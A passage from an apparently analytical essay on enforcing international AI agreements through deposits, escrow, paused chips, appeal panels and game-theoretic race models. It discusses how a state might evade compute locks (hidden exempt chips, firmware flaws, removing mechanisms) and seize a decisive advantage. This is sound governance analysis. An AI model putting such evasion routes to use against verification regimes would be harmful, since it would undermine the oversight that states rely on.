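Forfeiture of the deposit can be postponed until an appeal is decided with almost no loss of deterrence, as long as the gold stays with the custodian. If money is worth 4% a year, delaying the loss of $22.2 billion by 90 days reduces its present value by about $220 million, or 1%. Michigan now has a similar rule for unemployment benefits. A judge ruled that the agency can't collect an overpayment while the claimant's appeal is pending, according to The Michigan Star's *Audit*.

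The chips should stay paused during the appeal, because otherwise the training run could continue before a ruling. If they rent for $2 an hour each, a pause costs $4.8 million a day. If A is innocent, it would lose $432 million over a 90-day appeal, but only $48 million if a panel decided in ten days. Other fields already have fast panels. At the Olympic Games, sports arbitrators normally rule within 24 hours. In British construction disputes, an adjudicator has 28 days to decide, and the losing side must comply even if it then takes the case to court.

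Whether a pause is fair also depends on how often the alarm is right. The single test described earlier would cause about ten mistaken pauses for each justified one. Ten mistaken pauses of ten days each would cost $480 million, so pausing on a single alarm is worthwhile if the justified pause prevents more harm than that. A run worth $10 billion to A could easily do more than $480 million of harm to B. But if each pause stopped all of A's chips, at $1 billion a day, the justified pause would have to prevent $100 billion of harm, so an alarm should stop only the suspicious run.

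Other designs are gentler, but each gives a cheat something:

| Design | How it helps an honest A | What a cheat could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-day warning before any action | A can correct a wrong record before anything stops | Complete another third of the cap, or hide the evidence |
| Slowing the chips to a tenth of full speed | Some work continues | Complete nine more days of work in a 90-day appeal |
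| Exempting hospitals and other essential services | Patients and customers keep their services | Run forbidden work on the exempt chips |
| Compensating A for mistaken pauses | A recovers its losses | Provoke a false alarm, if the payment exceeds the loss |

A warning suits breaches that do no harm in ten days, such as a late report. Citron wants courts to insist on advance notice in nearly all cases, but she accepts that national security may outweigh it for people on a no-fly list.

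Slowing the chips works if the alarm comes early. If it came on day 10, nine more days of work would bring A to only two-thirds of the cap. If it came after day 20, A would pass the cap before the appeal ended. A slowed chip may also be useless to a hospital that needs an answer within seconds.

Smaller exemptions are safer. The baseline ruleset already allows small clusters, and the agreement could add a fixed number of chips for essential services. If A secretly combined 5,000 exempt chips, it would need 19 months to reach the cap, so inspectors would have time to find out.

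Compensation should come from a fund that both sides pay into. If B had to pay for every false alarm, it might not report a real one. The chips' records show how long they were idle, so a program could pay part of the claim within days. This would spare honest operators the long wait that Robodebt's victims have had.

### Measures that can and cannot be undone

| Measure | Can the parties undo it? | When should it begin? |
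|---|---|---|
| Extra inspection | Yes, apart from the secrets that inspectors have seen | On any alarm |
| Pausing one training run | Yes, from the last saved copy, though the time is lost | On one credible alarm |
| Freezing the deposit | Yes | On one credible alarm |
| Stopping all of A's large clusters | Only in part, because businesses may fail | After a fast panel has confirmed a serious breach |
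| Forfeiting the deposit | Hardly, once the recipient has spent it | After the appeal |
| Deleting the forbidden model | No | After the appeal, with a sealed copy kept until then |
| Publishing A's secrets | No | After the appeal, and only if no other penalty would do |

The panel needs stronger proof for the measures lower in the table. It can order a pause on evidence that will probably turn out to be wrong, because A gets its chips back if it is innocent. Before the panel takes the deposit or deletes a model, it should give A a full hearing, with the data centre's records and at least a summary of any secret evidence.

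A temporary measure can become permanent in practice, as Kadi's eleven-year freeze did, so each pause should lapse after ten days unless the panel renews it. Because A could otherwise wait out the ten days by refusing to admit the inspectors, the pause should continue for as long as A causes the delay.

The fuses in a FlexHEG enclosure don't fit this scheme, because they have to destroy the chip before an attacker can remove the lock. A technician's mistake or an earthquake might also set them off. If the design instead erased the secret keys the chip needs to run, inspectors could examine the device and load new keys after an accident. Where only fuses are strong enough, the fund should replace a destroyed chip unless the inspectors find signs of an attack.

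## Can any escrow outweigh the prize of winning the race to advanced AI?

In the earlier examples, a secret training run was worth $10 billion, and by the formula D > g/(p − e), a deposit of $22.2 billion was enough to outweigh it. But if the run gave A a decisive strategic advantage, A would gain power over B, the inspectors and the custodian, and might take its gold back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call such a position a "strategic monopoly" and compare the only state with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Nobody can put a dollar figure on that position, but it can be compared with what A would have if it kept the agreement.

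### A model of the race

Aarne and Petrie make this comparison for two blocs that have agreed to limit AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning the race is worth W, and losing it is worth 0. If one bloc secretly breaks the agreement, the other eventually notices and joins the race. With probability d, the race ends in a catastrophe that is worth 0 to both. Otherwise the bloc that broke the agreement first wins with probability q. It can therefore expect W(1 − d)q from breaking the agreement, which holds when

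W(1 − d)q < 1

With the values from their example, 1.5 for W and 0.1 for d, the agreement holds as long as q is below 1/1.35, or 0.74. A bloc would need nearly three-to-one odds of winning before it did better by racing. The result depends heavily on W, the value of winning. If W is 2, the limit on q drops to 0.56, just over even odds.

Aarne and Petrie base their value for d on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They double this because the researchers were allowing for the possibility that states would cooperate, and probably left out disasters such as a great-power war over AI. W is harder to estimate. It would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued every extra unit of territory and resources equally, and close to 1 for a state that mainly wanted to keep what it had.

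If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, even a bloc that is certain to win should not race. Setting q to 1 gives W(1 − d) < 1, or

d > 1 − 1/W

Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/W, which doesn't follow from their own condition. The risk must exceed 33% when W is 1.5 and 75% when W is 4. The printed version would give 67% and 25%, wrongly implying that a bigger prize makes racing easier to deter.

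The model probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable. It gives defeat the same value as catastrophe, though Aarne and Petrie accept that a state would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on q in their example falls from 0.74 to 0.68. A state with a large lead could also give up some of it to work more carefully, which would lower d and make racing more attractive.

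Other models differ on whether danger deters racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest can lead states to a moratorium once they expect a bad enough catastrophe. In its "trust game" case, both states prefer a joint pause, but each fears being the only one to pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that higher risk doesn't deter the race and widens the range of conditions in which rational developers deploy a system despite expecting to lose by it.

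The difference comes partly from what A expects B to do. Suppose W is 2, d is 0.1 and A is sure that B will race. If A also races and has even odds of winning, its expected payoff is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. If A waits and B's head start leaves it with a 20% chance of winning, its expected payoff is only 0.36. Raising d to 0.5 reduces these payoffs to 0.5 and 0.2, but racing is still two and a half times as good as waiting. The risk deters A only if A believes that its own restraint will prevent the race. An agreement can create that belief, provided A trusts B to keep it.

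### Adding a deposit

Aarne and Petrie's model doesn't include a deposit. The extension below is only an illustration and is not taken from their work.

Suppose A deposits something worth E, on the same scale as W, and forfeits it by breaking the agreement. If A wins the race, it recovers the deposit with probability r, by force or by threatening the custodian. A winner then ends up with W − (1 − r)E on average, so the agreement holds when

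(1 − d)q[W − (1 − r)E] < 1

Let d be 0.1 and q be 0.8. If W is 2 and there is no deposit, the left side is 1.44, so A will race. The table gives the deposit needed to stop A, and the figures for a larger prize.

| Chance that a winner recovers the deposit (r) | Deposit needed if winning is worth 2 | Deposit needed if winning is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 3.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 7.22 |
| 0.9 | 6.1 | 36 |
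| 1 | No deposit is enough | No deposit is enough |

Everything A keeps by honouring the agreement, including its territory, economy and security, is worth 1. A deposit of 0.61 is therefore about three-fifths of that value, and a deposit of 1.22 exceeds it. The calculation assumes that a state that has lost the race or suffered a catastrophe no longer cares about its gold. If it did care, a deposit of 0.44 would be enough when r is 0, but even that is far more than any government would hand over.

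A forfeiture can also work by making A less likely to win. Suppose A forfeits chips instead of gold, and losing them cuts q from 0.8 to 0.55. The left side of the condition is then 2 × 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.99, and the agreement just holds with no money at stake. Chips work better here because losing them hurts A while the race is still undecided, whereas A feels the loss of its gold mainly after winning, when it may be too rich to care and strong enough to take the gold back.

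### The power shift problem

A commitment made today has to bind a much more powerful state later, a difficulty Patell and Guest call the "power shift problem". They examine it for the United States, but it applies equally to A. Spending money now to show good intentions doesn't help, because an aggressive government gains even more from appearing peaceful and would spend just as much. A deposit is better in principle, since A loses it only by breaking its word.

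B also has to allow for a change of government in A. In Patell and Guest's model, B holds back from a preventive war only if

p ≤ c/V

where p is the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive, c is what the war would cost B, and V is what B would lose if A came to dominate it. If the war would cost B 10 units and domination would cost it 100, B will attack once it puts that chance above 10%.

An escrow agreement must also specify when the custodian returns the deposit. If the custodian returns it on a fixed date, A can wait until then and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest holding it until some years after A's AI reaches an agreed level of ability. B could use those years to catch up or to negotiate a new settlement.

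A could also attack the custodian with the weapons it had turned on B and recover the deposit. Patell and Guest partly address this by letting the custodian destroy the deposit as soon as it sees an attack, so that A would have to strike B and the custodian at the same moment. Chips would suit this much better than gold, which is very hard to destroy.

### Keeping the chips abroad

A deposit of AI chips would also need no return date, because the owner could keep using the chips throughout. Patell and Guest propose that the United States could house many of its chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

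In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues develop a similar idea for agreements between rivals. Both sides would verify and guard a data centre in a neutral country, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. They could start with a small share of their chips and increase it in step, so that both would gradually have more to lose by leaving the agreement.

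The share of chips seized would probably have to be large. As a crude rule, suppose that each side's chance of winning is proportional to its chips, and that A's head start makes each of its chips worth four of B's. With equal numbers, A wins with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Losing half its chips would cut this to 0.67, and with W at 2 and d at 0.1, A would still race. A would have to lose about 70% of its chips to bring q down to 0.55. If the host gave the seized chips to B, seizing about 53% would be enough, but B would then have a reason to accuse A falsely.

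The agreement should fix a percentage, not a number of chips, because the world's AI compute has recently been growing so fast that a fixed number would soon be a small part of the total. If A had hidden chips at home, the true percentage would be lower than it looked. A could also copy its trained models home before breaking the agreement. Seizing the chips would then slow A's next training run, but A would keep the models, though it would need chips at home to run them.

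A also has to trust the host. Harack and colleagues suggest using several countries as hosts, so that no single one could demand concessions by threatening a shutdown. They also warn that some problems in securing such a data centre against the most capable attackers have no publicly known robust solution. A would therefore be reluctant to keep its most valuable models there, and very reluctant to run military systems there.

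### Automatic degradation and sabotage

A penalty could instead act on assets that stay in A's territory, like the switch described earlier that would disable data centres or weapons after a first strike. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation, and compare it to an escrow in which the mechanism is the custodian. Negotiators could choose how long the assets stay locked and how quickly the penalty fades.

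If the mechanism disabled A's data centres, it would lower q, as the loss of chips abroad would. But A physically controls the assets and could try to remove the mechanism, or train new AI systems without it. Patell and Guest suggest that the trigger could cover any attempt to build such systems, though they regard this as much more speculative. B would also have to know that the mechanism would work. Forethought points out that checking this could be as hard as checking whether A was keeping the original promise.

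Another question is whether anyone should be able to stop the penalty, as the Security Council could have done for Iran. Without that power, a false alarm, such as a forged signal, could disable much of an innocent country's defences. But if A really had a decisive advantage, it might be able to force the voters to stop the penalty.

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on a threat that needs neither a deposit nor A's cooperation. If A made a bid for dominance, B would sabotage A's AI projects, by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. The threat would lower q, but B can sabotage only the projects it can find, and bombing a data centre might start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

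### When only one side escapes the lock

Aarne and Petrie's model also helps show how badly a lock could backfire if A secretly defeated it while B was still bound. Verification alone keeps q fairly close to 0.5, but q could be much higher if only B's chips are locked. If q is 0.9, W is 2 and d is 0.1, the left side of the condition is 1.62.

The average chance of escape is therefore a poor guide to how stable the agreement is. A lock may hold for years while nobody knows how to break it, and then the first state to find a flaw may be more tempted to break the agreement than it would have been with no lock. Opening sealed enclosures one at a time takes labour and might be noticed, but a firmware flaw could let A free a very large number of chips at once.

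A different form of escrow might help here, in which A and B each give a neutral panel a signed update that unlocks the other's chips. If the panel found A in breach, it would release the update that unlocks B's chips, which would bring q back towards 0.5. The panel would have to act within days and guard the updates well, since anyone who stole them could end the agreement.

Releasing B's chips would also start the same sudden race that can follow the collapse of an agreement based on verification alone. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a more dangerous race makes the agreement less likely to fail, because racing is less attractive, but it also makes the consequences of failure worse. When winning is worth 2 and d rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the limit on q rises from 0.56 to 0.71.

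*Strategic Preemption* presents a model in which verification slows the race during development but introduces instability in the final "breakout" stage. An agreement that had worked well for years could therefore be at risk when one more training run might settle the race.

### Sharing the prize before anyone wins it

A and B could also make winning less attractive by agreeing early to share the gains. In Forethought's example, where each side values every tenfold increase equally, a 50% chance of winning 10,000 units is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each side 5,000.

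The deal becomes harder to make as one side pulls ahead. If A's chance of winning is p, A needs at least 10^(4p) units to prefer a deal, and B needs at least 10^(4(1 − p)). The rest of the 10,000 units is the surplus they can divide.

| A's chance of winning | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
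| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an even split to racing only while A's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Forethought also shows that, whatever the current odds, the surplus can be expected to shrink over time as events reveal who is likely to win. A leader might still want to wait for better terms, but the trailing side can offer it a larger share for settling now and still benefit.

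In Aarne and Petrie's terms, winning in this example is worth only 1.08 times as much as sharing, because Forethought's scale values 10,000 units at 4 and 5,000 units at 3.7. A catastrophe risk of just under 8% would then make racing worse than sharing, even for a side that was certain to win. If A valued every unit equally, winning would be worth twice as much as sharing, and the risk would have to exceed 50%. The case for an early deal therefore depends on governments valuing their second 5,000 units much less than their first.

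It also depends on enforcement, to which escrow can contribute very little. Each side in the example has 10 units today, so even if A deposited everything it owned, it would be staking a thousandth of what it could win. An adequate deposit would require wealth that doesn't exist yet, and by the time it does, the winner may control it.

Some sharing could begin earlier. Aarne and Petrie suggest that A could share its best models with B through locked chips. B could use the models privately but couldn't copy them or remove their safeguards, and A couldn't take them back. In principle, A's chips could be designed not to run a new model until B had received it, but this would be hard to build without a trusted third party acting much like an escrow agent.

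The side that is behind could also offer the leader concessions. Suppose A and B each get 1 from an equal agreement, and the winner of a race gets 2. If d is 0.1 and A would have an 80% chance of winning by defecting first, A can expect 1.44 from racing and needs at least that much to stay in the agreement. If B would have a 40% chance by defecting first, it needs 0.72. Together they need 2.16, more than the 2 available. If faster detection cut A's chance to 70%, the total would fall to 1.98 and a bargain would be possible. Fearon's gunslingers faced the same obstacle, a first-strike advantage too large for any division to satisfy both.

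### Growth in matched steps

Forethought suggests that A and B could avoid a single decisive moment by growing at the same pace. They would keep roughly their starting balance of power, and each would retaliate if the other moved ahead too quickly. This would work only if each side could observe the other's strength, both cared enough about future cooperation, and no single breach could be decisive.

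Suppose each step is so small that cheating on it raises a side's chance of winning only from 50% to 52%. With W at 2 and d at 0.1, the left side of the condition is 0.94, so the agreement holds without a deposit. Forethought compares this to the American and Soviet treaties limiting nuclear arsenals, which relied on satellites and, later, on inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that neither side could attack without fear of retaliation.

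Small steps are harder to guarantee with AI. Forethought warns that a state might be able to build up the crucial technology in secret while appearing to keep pace until it was too late. Equal limits on each training run wouldn't necessarily keep the sides equal either. Aarne and Petrie point out that the state with more chips overall could use them to run AI researchers, which would find better methods and widen its lead.

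A and B could also agree on terms for 20 years and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, when its members would know more about the continent's resources. A time limit makes a deal easier to sign, but as the end approaches, each side has a reason to race for a stronger bargaining position.

### Could anyone win outright?

All these calculations assume that someone can win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief behind this: that a leader in AI could eventually develop weapons and cyberattacks powerful enough to disable its rivals' means of retaliation, and then keep its lead indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, for example, that AI might reveal the positions of nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers.

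Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible. A would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. If B had even a few nuclear submarines that A couldn't find, A would be risking its own cities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligent system carried them out. They also cite others who expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly.

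If the doubters are right, escrow becomes much more useful. B could still retaliate, so winning would be worth less, and the custodian would have less reason to give in. With d at 0.1 and q at 0.8, an agreement holds without a deposit when winning is worth 1.3. When winning is worth 1.5, a deposit of about 0.11 is enough if A can't recover it. That is still a very large sum for a state, but less than a fifth of the 0.61 needed when winning is worth 2.

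However, governments will act on what they believe, and they may believe in a decisive advantage that doesn't exist. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Uncertainty can also make reassurance easier. Patell and Guest point out that B may doubt that A will gain such an advantage, that A would use it, or that it would last. A deposit then needs to reduce B's fear only enough to keep B from attacking, and to last only until B catches up.
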